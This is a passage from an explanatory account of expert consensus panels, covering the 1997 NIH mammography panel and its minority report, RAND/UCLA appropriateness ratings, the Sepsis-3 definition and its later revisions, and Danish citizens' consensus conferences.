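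The draft did not contain the 16% figure. The panel had written only that "some studies" showed fewer deaths after ten years and that other factors might explain this. The Swedish researchers, whose results had prompted the conference, took this as a dismissal. Ingvar Andersson, who led the trial in Malmö, is the most persuasive of the critics because he was himself sceptical about screening. By his figures, annual screening of 10,000 women for ten years would prevent 15 deaths and cause 1,250 false alarms, and he did not think the benefit justified the false alarms. He still said that the panel's two sentences on the trials did not reflect the state of knowledge.

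Another speaker asked about a meta-analysis that nobody had presented. Donald Berry, the panel's statistician, replied that he had run one himself to check that the new data did not change the overall picture much. The audience could not examine his calculation.

The objections improved the final statement, which the panel completed some weeks later, but did not change its advice. The panel gave the 16% with its confidence interval and listed the reasons why the trials might understate the benefit. It also made the passage on radiation more cautious, adding that nobody had demonstrated a breast cancer caused by the dose used in mammography. It still advised that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, that each woman should decide for herself with good information, and that insurers should pay if she chose to have one.

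### Two texts, one percentage point apart

All the panelists supported the draft in January. Over the following weeks, two of them, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the obstetrician and gynaecologist Ruthann Zern, came to disagree with parts of it and wrote a minority report. It was the third in more than 100 conferences.

Sullivan had hinted at his position on the day the draft came out, when he said he would tell most women in their forties that an annual mammogram was likely to benefit them. Jeanne Petrek, a breast surgeon, went further, saying women of that age should have one every year. The Cancer Letter listed Petrek among 13 panelists in January, but the published statement lists 12, without her, and the foreword doesn't explain why.

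| | Majority (10 members) | Minority (2 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in breast cancer deaths | 16% after about ten years, possibly due to other factors such as mammograms after 50 | 17%, statistically significant and probably an underestimate |
| Radiation | Perhaps 1 extra death per 10,000 women, though the true figure could be much higher or zero | No measurable harm |
| Finding DCIS | Some women may have treatment they do not need | A goal of screening, and therefore a benefit |
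| False alarms | A risk to weigh against the benefits, along with the anxiety they cause | A real risk, but extra X-rays matter little and biopsies are only slightly more often needless than for women in their fifties |
| Advice | Each woman should decide for herself | Doctors should encourage routine screening, and women may refuse |

The two sides differed by one percentage point on the most important number. Sullivan and Zern wrote that most of the panel did not accept that there was a statistically significant reduction in deaths, but the majority's own confidence interval excludes zero, which is what statistical significance normally means. The majority instead doubted whether mammograms before age 50 had caused the reduction. This was a factual disagreement, and the panel named two trials then under way that might help settle it.

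The dispute about DCIS was partly about definitions. Both sides admitted that nobody could tell which of these growths would become invasive. Sullivan and Zern argued that doctors classify all DCIS as cancer, so finding it must be a benefit. The majority worried that a patient might go through treatment for a growth that would never have harmed her, and classifying the growth as cancer does not answer that worry.

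Both sides accepted that every eight biopsies found two cancers, but they disagreed about how much weight to give the six needless operations, which was a disagreement about values.

The majority and minority disagreed most sharply over how much proof a recommendation needs. The majority distinguished between advising a relative, a patient and a whole population. It wanted the strongest evidence for advice to a population, because that advice would go to millions of healthy people. A doctor could therefore recommend a mammogram to a particular patient and still think the evidence too weak for a general rule. Sullivan and Zern rejected the distinction. They wrote that if they thought a mammogram right for a 45-year-old relative, they would recommend it to 45-year-old women in general.

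Both positions are reasonable, but one panelist took the majority's to an extreme. Constance Rufenbarger, who worked for a breast cancer charity, said a general recommendation would require data that "irrefutably support screening" and a guarantee of early detection and cure, a standard that hardly any medical advice could meet.

The minority report made this comparison possible. From the majority's text alone, a reader would have learned that the evidence was uncertain, but not that two members who had heard all of it would still encourage screening, or which steps in the majority's argument they rejected. A woman who is not much troubled by false alarms can accept the majority's numbers and still follow the minority's advice. The final statement therefore does well on contestability, except that the majority never replies to Sullivan and Zern, who quote and challenge particular sentences.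 Readers don't learn, for example, how the majority would have defended its treatment of DCIS.

### Nine weeks of politics

Klausner, NCI's director, was in the audience at the closing press conference. When a reporter asked for his opinion, he said that the data supported screening women in their forties and that the panel had not given women all the evidence they needed. In his Senate testimony two weeks later, he said he agreed that each woman should make her own informed decision, but he objected to the draft's tone and balance, which he thought played down the benefits and overstated the risks. By then, newspapers had been reporting for days that he had rejected the panel's conclusions.

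On February 4, twelve days after the conference, the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to urge NCI's advisory board to consider restoring the advice that NCI had dropped in 1993. Failing that, the Senate wanted the public referred to other organisations' guidelines until there were more definitive data. In the same resolution, the senators called for more studies of the benefits of screening at this age, conceding much of the panel's point about uncertainty. The panelist Susan Chu defended the statement in testimony before Congress, saying that the panel should not "create certainty where there is none" (quoted in Epi Monitor's *Review of Epidemiologic Data on Breast Cancer Screening Evokes Strong Reactions*).

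The advisory board then came under pressure. Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NCI's budget, held four hearings. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (1997) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Specter threatened to call for Klausner's resignation, which Specter denied. Officials at the White House and the health department wanted NCI to follow the American Cancer Society, which had just recommended yearly mammograms from age 40.

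The board announced its decision on March 27, nine weeks after the conference. By 17 votes to 1, it recommended mammograms every one to two years for women in their forties at average risk, and NCI adopted the recommendation. The epidemiologist Kay Dickersin cast the one vote against. Other board members said she objected because the full board had moved the recommendation ahead of the passage about uncertainty.

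Board members insisted that politicians did not decide the outcome, and some evidence supports them. The board refused to recommend the annual screening that the administration wanted, and in 1993 it had already voted overwhelmingly not to rush into dropping the old advice. The political pressure certainly affected the timing, though, and one member, Ellen Stovall, said she would have preferred a few more months. Epi Monitor's *National Cancer Institute Ignores Advice of Consensus Panel on Mammograms* points out that the board reviewed no new data. The standard of proof had changed instead. Frederick Li, who helped lead the board's work on the question, described moving from "a scientific judgment to a judgment regarding public policy", and said that this made other views easier to understand. The board had come close to the position of Sullivan and Zern, although nothing suggests that their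 report persuaded it.

Outsiders had good reasons to find the panel credible. Its members had no financial stake in the answer. Dickersin noted that radiologists and hospitals, by contrast, earned money from mammograms, and that health insurers had an interest in keeping costs down. But the panel weakened its position by leaving out figures that everyone at the conference had just heard. Even the board's chair, Barbara Rimer, complained that it had neither reported the new data nor refuted them. The final statement addressed much of this criticism, but it came too late. Klausner was still referring to a draft the day after the Senate vote, so the senators had apparently taken their position before the minority report came out.

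An earlier minority report might not have saved the panel's advice either. Dickersin thought many advisers supported a recommendation because women might otherwise lose insurance cover for mammograms. All 12 panelists had tried to prevent this by saying that insurers should pay, but they had no power to require it, so a firm recommendation was safer for anyone worried about cover.

### The recommendation since 1997

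The argument started again in 2009, when the US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades preventive care, gave mammograms for women in their forties a C, meaning it did not recommend them routinely. Its vice chair advised women to talk to their doctors and make an informed decision, much as the 1997 majority had. The health secretary publicly distanced the government from the recommendation, and Congress excluded it from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that requires insurers to pay in full for services graded A or B. The task force proposed essentially the same advice in 2015 and confirmed it in 2016.

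In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force changed its recommendation, giving a B grade to mammograms every two years from the age of 40. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* gives two reasons, a rise in breast cancer among women under 50 and new modelling of the benefits and harms. Neither reason was available to the panel in 1997, so the change does not prove that Sullivan and Zern were right.

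The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, drew on the same systematic reviews as the task force, along with work by Canadian and European bodies, but reached a different conclusion. Its *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* (2026) recommends routine screening from age 50. It advises women in their forties to discuss screening with their doctors, because the harms may outweigh the uncertain benefits. HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) reports that two radiology societies called the guidance "outdated and hyperbolic" and said women should start annual screening at 40. Doctors are still divided along much the same lines after 29 years of further research, which suggests that more data alone will not end a dispute about how much proof to demand and how to weigh false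 alarms.

The task force is now under political pressure. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed its chair and vice chair in May 2026 and named eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). In November, the task force met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. None of the three on the agenda concerned breast cancer, so the 2024 B grade remained in effect.

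Some members said that health department officials had edited the panel's recommendation on cervical cancer, and asked to send the text out for public comment again. They were told that the changes were merely editorial. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) objects that the public cannot judge the edits without seeing the original text beside the final one. The 1997 mammography panel lost the argument over policy, but it kept control of its text, and anyone can still read what the ten-member majority and the two-member minority wrote.

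## Medical panels that vote: appropriateness ratings and the definition of sepsis

The 12 mammography panelists argued in one room over a single text. Two of them disagreed with the rest, which readers learned only because those two wrote a minority report. On other medical panels, members rate or vote on each point separately, so the organisers can publish how far the panel agreed even if nobody has the time or courage to write a dissent. Doctors have used such votes to judge which patients should have an operation and, in 2016, to redefine sepsis, a deadly complication of infection.

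### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, the institute that later evaluated the NIH conferences, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to forecast political, military and technological events. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The organisers send a questionnaire to a group of experts.
2. Each expert answers alone, and the others never learn who gave which answer.
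3. The organisers tabulate the answers and send everyone a summary.
4. The experts answer the same questions again, and may change their minds.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers converge or stop changing.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor and lets the professor change an answer without embarrassment. Participants don't have to travel, so the group can be large, as in a 2026 study that used the method to rate 24 AI risks.

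Experts in a Delphi study may see each other's numbers without finding out what the numbers refer to. Ada and Ben gave different risks of "catastrophe" only because they defined it differently. In a Delphi study, each might move towards the average out of modesty, and the organisers would record a consensus on a figure that neither had any reason to believe. Organisers can reduce this danger by circulating written reasons with the numbers. But convergence alone is weak evidence that the experts have learned anything from each other.

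### Rating precisely described patients

In the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a version of the method that adds a meeting. The physician Robert Brook suspected that some patients were having unnecessary operations while others were not getting operations they needed. Clinical trials could not settle this because they rarely covered the full range of patients doctors saw. The RAND/UCLA method uses a panel to extend the evidence from trials to the other patients. It counts a procedure as appropriate if the expected health benefit exceeds the expected harm by enough to make the procedure worth doing, regardless of cost.

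The researchers start with a literature review, which takes at least six months of work if nobody has done one before. Meanwhile, experienced clinicians help them draw up a list of cases. One case, for heart surgery or the widening of a blocked artery, is a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries (but not the upper part of the main artery at the front of the heart), a heart that pumps out 30% to 50% of its blood with each beat, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Each patient should fit only one case, and the patients within a case should be similar enough for one verdict to suit them all. Lists have run from about 200 cases for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

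The panelists receive the review, the list and a definition of every term in it. At home, each panelist rates every case from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for a day or two under a trained moderator. Each panelist has a sheet showing the distribution of ratings and their own rating for each case, but not who gave the others. The group discusses the cases where the ratings diverged, and may rewrite a case or definition that panelists had interpreted differently. Finally, everyone rates all the cases again in private.

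The meeting is meant to separate what Fitch and colleagues call "real" disagreement about a treatment from "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding. It would have exposed the misunderstanding between Ada and Ben. The moderator does not press the panel to agree. Fitch and colleagues think "consensus method" is the wrong name for the procedure because it is meant to detect whether experts agree.

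The researchers classify each case by the median, or middle, of its nine ratings. The procedure counts as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panelists disagree, the case counts as uncertain whatever the median. Researchers have used several definitions of disagreement. Under the classic rule for nine panelists, the panel disagrees if at least three members rate the case 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The panel agrees if no more than two members rate the case outside the three-point band that contains the median.

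Here are two invented sets of ratings with the same median:

| | Ratings, in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 6, 7, 7, 7, **7**, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Agreement: appropriate |
| Second case | 1, 2, 3, 6, **7**, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Disagreement: uncertain |

Reporting only the medians would give the same result for both cases. In the second, though, three doctors think the operation would do more harm than good, and the rule prevents the other six from outvoting them.

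The label "uncertain" can mean that all nine doctors rated a case 5 or that the panel split between 1 and 9. A single 5 is also ambiguous, because the instructions let panelists use it both when benefits and harms are about equal and when they cannot judge. A reader who wants to challenge a verdict therefore needs to see the ratings as well as the label.

### Would another panel give the same ratings?

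Measuring how much a panel's verdicts depend on its members requires more than one panel. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran the whole procedure in parallel with three panels of nine experts for each of two treatments, coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart by surgery or by widening an artery) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). The three panels for each treatment rated the same cases independently.

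When the researchers compared the heart panels two at a time, the panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate in 95%, 94% and 96% of cases. For hysterectomy, the figures were 88%, 70% and 74%.

These percentages make the method look more reliable than it is, because they include agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two panels each called 5% of cases inappropriate, choosing them at random. They would still agree on about 90% of cases, because both would usually answer "not inappropriate" (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the panels still each called 5% of cases inappropriate but agreed on 95% of cases, their kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected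 by chance.

Shekelle and colleagues found moderate agreement on inappropriate use, with kappas of 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which patients needed the treatment, with a kappa of 0.83. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. They concluded that the ratings could help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves decide an individual's treatment.

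Fitch and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on hysterectomy to weaker trial evidence. That is plausible, but the almost identical kappas for inappropriate use suggest that some of the gap in the raw percentages comes from how often the panels gave each verdict. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed the wider research on surgical procedures and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*.

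Shekelle and colleagues drew all the panels for a treatment from the same specialties in the same proportions, so their figures do not show how changing the mix affects the ratings. Other work at RAND addresses this question. In 1996 James Kahan and colleagues reported that doctors who perform a procedure rate it as appropriate more often than other doctors on the same panel. They may know its benefits better, or they may be inclined to believe in their own work, and the ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

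Near a cut-off, a small difference in panellists' attitudes can change the verdict. If five surgeons rate an operation 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and four family doctors rate it 4, 5, 5 and 6, the median is 7 and the operation counts as appropriate. If the organisers replace one of the surgeons who gave a 7 with a family doctor who gives a 5, the median falls to 6 and the operation becomes uncertain, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Publishing the ratings by specialty would let readers see how much the verdict depended on who was on the panel.

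### Why doctors disputed the definition of sepsis

Panels can also vote on what a word means. In 1991 a consensus conference defined sepsis as an infection together with a "systemic inflammatory response syndrome", or SIRS. A patient had SIRS if at least two of these four signs were present:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C;
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute;
- fast breathing (more than 20 breaths a minute) or low carbon dioxide in the blood;
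- an abnormal white blood cell count.

If the patient's organs were also failing, the conference called it severe sepsis. A second conference in 2001 lengthened the list of signs but left the definitions much as they were.

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) presents the critics' case against SIRS. The criteria were too broad, because fever and a fast pulse are often a healthy response to infection, and many hospital patients meet the criteria without ever having an infection. They were also too narrow. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients admitted to intensive care with an infection and a newly failing organ had fewer than two of the four signs, so they did not meet the definition of sepsis.

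Researchers also used different cut-offs for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which the circulation fails, and reported death rates varied fourfold. Someone comparing two hospitals could not tell whether one treated patients better or counted different patients as having septic shock.

### What the task force put to a vote and what it tested

In January 2014, the Society of Critical Care Medicine and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine set up a task force of 19 specialists in intensive care, infectious disease, surgery and lung medicine. The two chairs chose the members for their expertise in sepsis, whereas an NIH panel excluded anyone who had published on the panel's topic.

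The task force distinguished the definition of an illness, which describes what it is, from the clinical criteria, which are signs by which a doctor or researcher can recognise it. Earlier panels had not kept the two separate. The members agreed through discussion that sepsis is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to the infection damages its organs. They then asked which measurements would best identify patients with this condition.

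Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, compared the candidates on the records of 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. From 1.3 million visits they selected 148,907 in which doctors had suspected an infection, which they recognised by orders for both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. About 4% of these patients died in hospital. The researchers used half of the records to develop a new score and the other half to test it against three existing ones:

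- SIRS, the four signs from 1991;
- SOFA, which gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six organ systems;
- LODS, a more complicated score for failing organs.

The new score, quick SOFA (qSOFA), needs no laboratory tests. A patient gets one point each for fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute), low blood pressure (a systolic pressure of 100 or less) and an altered mental state.

To compare the scores, the researchers used each one, along with the patients' age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, to predict who would die. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect prediction would score 1.

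| | In intensive care | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses only | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| With SIRS | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| With qSOFA | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| With SOFA | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| With LODS | 0.75 | 0.82 |

SIRS came last in both settings. LODS did slightly better than SOFA, but the task force chose SOFA because it was simpler and doctors knew it better. Under the new definition, a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis if the SOFA score rises by two points or more, which is associated with a risk of death of about 10%. Outside intensive care, two points on qSOFA should prompt a doctor to look for failing organs. The task force dropped the term "severe sepsis" because the new definition already covers only severe cases.

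Some experts wanted to make a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when cells are under stress, compulsory for recognising sepsis. In a group of Californian hospitals that measured lactate often, adding it to qSOFA improved the prediction only from 0.79 to 0.80. The data could not show whether this gain justified the cost, and the task force decided that it did not.

For septic shock, the data did support including lactate in the definition. In an international registry, 42% of patients died if they had both raised lactate and low blood pressure that needed drugs because fluids had not corrected it. The death rate was 30% for patients with only the blood pressure problem and 26% for those with only raised lactate. But some members objected that hospitals in poor countries often cannot measure lactate and so could never diagnose septic shock, an objection that data on death rates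 could not resolve. The task force voted 13 to 5 to require both signs, and said that doctors without a lactate test might use a working diagnosis based on other signs.

Other votes were also divided. Fourteen of 17 members agreed on which measure of low blood pressure to use, mainly because hospitals recorded it most often. Only 11 of 17 agreed that raised lactate reflects a fault in the cells. Singer and colleagues published the counts, so readers could see which parts of the definition had the weakest support. NIH panels each issued a single text, which seldom showed this.

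### Deaths as a test of a definition

No laboratory test can establish that a patient has sepsis, so the researchers could not check the criteria against a list of correct diagnoses. They relied instead on a premise both sides of the dispute accepted: sepsis is more dangerous than an ordinary infection, so infected patients who have it should die more often, or spend longer in intensive care, than those who do not. Hospitals record deaths in the same way whatever their doctors believe about inflammation. Supporters of SIRS and supporters of SOFA could therefore disagree about the biology but accept the same test of which score performed better.

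People who want to define AGI or loss of control have no comparable records. They would first have to agree on an observable outcome that should accompany the term, then collect enough cases to compare definitions.

The test also had limits in medicine. It applied only to the criteria, because no clinical measurement captures a "dysregulated host response", as Singer and colleagues acknowledge. A score can also predict death without being specific to sepsis. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis*, a 2020 study of roughly 800 intensive care patients, found that a two-point rise in SOFA was linked to death about as strongly in patients without an infection as in those with one. SOFA measures how ill patients are, so doctors still have to judge whether infection is the cause.

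*Clinical Criteria to Identify Patients With Sepsis* (2016), a letter to the journal that published the study, promptly objected that some of the differences were also small in practice. The study's own figures support this for patients outside intensive care. Two or more SOFA points identified 68% of the patients who died, and two or more SIRS signs identified 64%. Among the survivors, 67% scored below two on SOFA and 65% scored below two on SIRS. In intensive care, 91% of patients with a suspected infection had at least two SOFA points, so the new threshold excluded few of them.

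qSOFA made more of a difference. Two points identified 70% of the deaths outside intensive care, while 78% of survivors scored lower. Applied to the 66,522 patients in the test group, these rates mean that qSOFA would have flagged about 14,000 survivors, compared with about 23,000 for SIRS. But some of the extra people flagged by SIRS may have survived precisely because doctors noticed them early and gave them antibiotics. A comparison based on deaths counts such patients as false alarms.

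### Who refused the new definition

Thirty-one professional societies endorsed Sepsis-3. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* adopted its definition and SOFA threshold the same year. The American College of Chest Physicians, which had co-sponsored the 1991 conference, and the American College of Emergency Physicians did not endorse Sepsis-3. Steven Simpson, a lung and intensive care specialist, argued in the chest physicians' journal that hospitals had saved lives by looking for the old signs and treating patients early, and that the new criteria would encourage doctors to wait until organs were failing.

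The Latin American Sepsis Institute withheld its endorsement for similar reasons. In *Getting a consensus*, Machado, Assunção and colleagues (2016) considered the definition's use in middle-income countries, where patients often reach hospital late and laboratory tests may be slow or unavailable. A stricter definition leads to more deaths there if staff use it to decide when to start treatment.

Singer and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They wrote that a low SOFA or qSOFA score should never delay treatment, and that the SIRS signs might still help doctors recognise an infection. So the two sides disagreed less about which patients were likely to die than about what busy hospital staff would do with the new criteria. They also weighed the errors differently. Doctors who look for SIRS give many people antibiotics and tests they do not need, while those who wait for two points on qSOFA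 treat fewer people unnecessarily but find some patients with sepsis too late. This resembles the dispute over false alarms in mammography, except that a missed case of sepsis can kill within days.

The make-up of the task force probably contributed to the refusals. All 19 members worked in high-income countries, and their listed specialties did not include emergency medicine, although emergency departments were one of the main places where doctors were meant to use qSOFA. Most of the task force's patient records came from the United States. Doctors from the missing groups might not have changed the figures, but they could have raised their objections before the vote instead of after publication.

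Medicare also kept "severe sepsis" in the measure it uses to judge hospitals' care. An American hospital could therefore use one definition for research and another for its official reports. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied four established sets of criteria, including the 1991 definition, Sepsis-3 and Medicare's measure, to 286,759 hospital stays at one centre in St. Louis. The four sets identified different numbers of patients. The task force had hoped to end such inconsistency.

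Some readers also confused the new scheme's two scores, SOFA and qSOFA, because their names are so similar. *Sepsis Definitions*, an article for emergency doctors, gives two points on qSOFA as the clinical sign of sepsis, but the task force had chosen SOFA for that purpose and meant qSOFA only as a prompt to look further.

### Revisions up to 2026

A later study of about 180,000 intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand, described in the review *Sepsis*, confirmed that SOFA predicted death much better than SIRS. SOFA scored 0.753 on the scale used above, SIRS 0.589, and qSOFA only 0.607. qSOFA did better in emergency departments, where another study cited in the review found that it predicted deaths more accurately than SIRS.

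But doctors needed a tool to find patients with sepsis, which is different from predicting deaths. The sepsis researcher Chanu Rhee and his colleagues examined the records of a million adults from more than 100 hospitals. Rhee told Physician's Weekly that only one in three patients with a positive qSOFA on admission had a suspected infection, and only one in six had clinical evidence of sepsis. Seymour and colleagues had tested the score only on patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, and had warned that it could not distinguish infected patients from others.

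The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines for the two societies that had set up the task force, accepted the new definitions in 2017 but not qSOFA. In 2021 it strongly recommended against using qSOFA as the only screening tool, according to *Comparison of selected recommendation statements* (2026). The current version, on the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* page, recommends three early warning scores or SIRS over qSOFA. The early warning scores combine routine measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. The reason for the recommendation is that qSOFA misses more cases, according to NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*. SIRS has thus returned as a screening tool, although it is no longer part of the definition of sepsis.

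*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the full guidelines and defines sepsis as "life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection". The guidelines describe this definition as consistent with Sepsis-3, but they omit the Sepsis-3 phrase about a dysregulated host response, which nobody could measure. Their advice applies to any patient who has sepsis by local standards, and it draws on studies that used older definitions. Doctors who never accepted Sepsis-3 can therefore follow the guidelines without adopting its definition.

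The committee was much broader than the 2016 task force. It had 69 members from 23 countries, and 38% had worked in low- or middle-income countries. Simpson and Flavia Machado, who had both criticised Sepsis-3, served alongside Derek Angus, the senior author of both 2016 papers. A recommendation needed the support of 80% of the eligible members who voted. The committee could reword a new or updated recommendation and vote on it again up to twice.

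When the evidence was too limited for a recommendation, the committee sometimes published what its members did in their own hospitals. For example, it made no recommendation on methylene blue, a last-resort drug for septic shock, but reported that 69% of the panelists never or almost never used it, 23% sometimes did, and the rest usually or almost always did.

SOFA was due for revision because its thresholds were 30 years old and came from expert opinion. In October 2025, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published a replacement in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. Experts first worked through five stages of a modified Delphi process, and the researchers then developed and tested the score with data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The 2016 definition of sepsis stayed in place, and the guidelines published in spring 2026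 still cited it.

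## The Danish consensus conference and its use abroad

The specialists who redefined sepsis probably lost some support by leaving emergency doctors off the task force. In the 1980s, Danish organisers had gone much further in changing who sits on a panel. They kept the public hearings of the American consensus conference and its statement written overnight, but filled the panel with people who had no professional connection to the subject and whom the experts had to persuade.

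### From doctors to citizens

At first Denmark copied the NIH format with only small changes. A committee of the Danish Medical Research Council held its first conference in November 1983 on the early detection of breast cancer, which had also been the subject of the first NIH conference. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes the six medical conferences held up to 1989. The first two were meant partly to test whether the method suited a country with no long tradition of public hearings. The panels consisted of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives, and each conference cost about $50,000.

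The Danish panels had a longer single block of time to question the experts. About 15 experts spoke on the first day, and listeners could ask only for brief clarifications. The panel prepared questions that evening and questioned the experts for three or four hours the next morning. This restored a little of the cross-examination that Jacoby found lacking at NIH, although the panel asked the questions, not an opposing expert.

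The panel then wrote through the night and presented its statement on the third morning, when it would correct factual errors but nothing else. A 1983 panel found no evidence that mammography screening worked and declined to recommend it for all women. The experts at the conference believed the opposite and were dissatisfied with the statement. Denmark did not introduce general screening in the years that followed, though Sweden did. Jorgensen believes the conferences influenced health planners, but concedes that nobody had formally evaluated them.

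Other Danish organisations soon borrowed the idea, and the most important was the Danish Board of Technology. Parliament had set it up in the mid-1980s, when many Danes were worried about technologies such as nuclear power, and had told it to stimulate public debate. In 1987 the Board held a consensus conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, explains that the Board put lay citizens at the centre because it wanted policymakers to understand the social setting of new technologies and the public to have an informed argument about them.

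Neutral panelists are also easier to find among lay citizens than among doctors, because lay citizens are unlikely to have published on the subject. Australia's first citizens' panel, on genetically modified food in 1999, included a stockbroker, a tarot reader and a furniture maker. But lay panelists start with little knowledge, so they depend on the speakers they hear even more than doctors do.

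### How a citizens' conference works

Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010) describes how the Board recruited a panel. It invited a random sample of 2,000 people, and anyone interested wrote a letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. The Board narrowed the applicants to between 120 and 150, and then to about 14 people of different ages, occupations, education levels and regions. It also tried to exclude applicants who concealed that they were experts.

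The citizens gave up about eight days over three months:

1. A planning committee approves an introduction to the subject, often by a science journalist, and the citizens read it.
2. The citizens meet for two preparatory weekends, where they learn about the subject and get to know each other.
3. By the end of the second weekend, they have written the questions for the conference and chosen the experts from a list that the committee has drawn up.
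4. On the first day of the conference, the experts answer these questions in public.
5. On the second day, the citizens ask follow-up questions, and the audience joins the discussion.
6. The citizens then withdraw and write their document, which usually takes until the end of the third day.
7. On the fourth morning, they read it aloud to the experts, the audience and the press.

A facilitator with no expertise in the subject helps the citizens work together but does not write for them. According to Hendriks, the experts at some conferences may reply to the document, and the citizens then decide whether to revise it. This right to reply is broader than the right to correct factual errors in the Danish medical format.

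The third step differs most from the NIH process, in which planners wrote the questions and picked the speakers. The Danish planning committee still had plenty of influence, since it chose the topic and drew up the list of experts, but the citizens could ask about cost, fairness or anything else the committee had overlooked. An NIH panel on liver transplants had to leave those matters to people in the audience.

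### Economists before a lay panel

In May 2003 the Board held a consensus conference on environmental economics, a method experts use to put a price on environmental benefits and damage so that governments can compare them with other costs. Blok (2007) studied the conference in *Experts on public trial*. The subject was already political. A right-of-centre government had come to power in 2001 with the slogan "more environment for money" and put the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists, in charge of a new institute that carried out such calculations.

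The panel heard 19 experts. Nine were economists by training, seven of whom specialised in the environment. The others included natural and political scientists, an environmental sociologist, a member of parliament, and representatives of Denmark's Ethical Council and a nature conservation group. Blok finds it curious that none of the experts called themselves an ecological economist, since Denmark had several and they reject some of the assumptions of mainstream environmental economics.

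The economists defended their method with four main arguments:

- Practitioners agreed on the basic principles and methods.
- Even a very uncertain price was better than none, because governments tend to ignore what has no price.
- Much of the uncertainty came from gaps in natural science, not from economics.
- Economists supplied the facts and left the values to politicians.

The sociologist attacked the last of these by proposing a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year it lies in the future. Suppose pollution will cause a million kroner of damage in 50 years. At a rate of 3%, economists value that damage today at about 228,000 kroner (1,000,000 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰), at 6% about 54,000, and at zero the full million. A project that prevents the damage for 100,000 kroner today is therefore worth its cost at 3%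 but not at 6%.

A discount rate of zero would make many of the economists' methods unusable, as the sociologist knew. But to explain why zero was wrong, the economists had to say which rate was right, and they gave different answers. The dispute was at least partly about values, because the rate helps determine how much the interests of future generations count.

A natural scientist exposed a disagreement about what "uncertainty" meant. The economists mostly meant missing data, whereas he also meant harms that nobody had yet thought to look for. More data would reduce the first kind but might do little about the second.

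The citizens concluded that environmental economics could be "a useful practical tool" under certain conditions. They said that economists should always state their uncertainties clearly and publicly, and that experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine should help to design and check the studies. Politicians should set the goals of environmental policy, and "ethical considerations should not be left to economists". The citizens also noted that economists disagreed about the discount rate, and wanted them to agree on one so that nobody could choose a rate to suit a desired result. This request is hard to reconcile with the one about ethics, because if economists settle the rate among themselves, they also help settle how much future generations matter.

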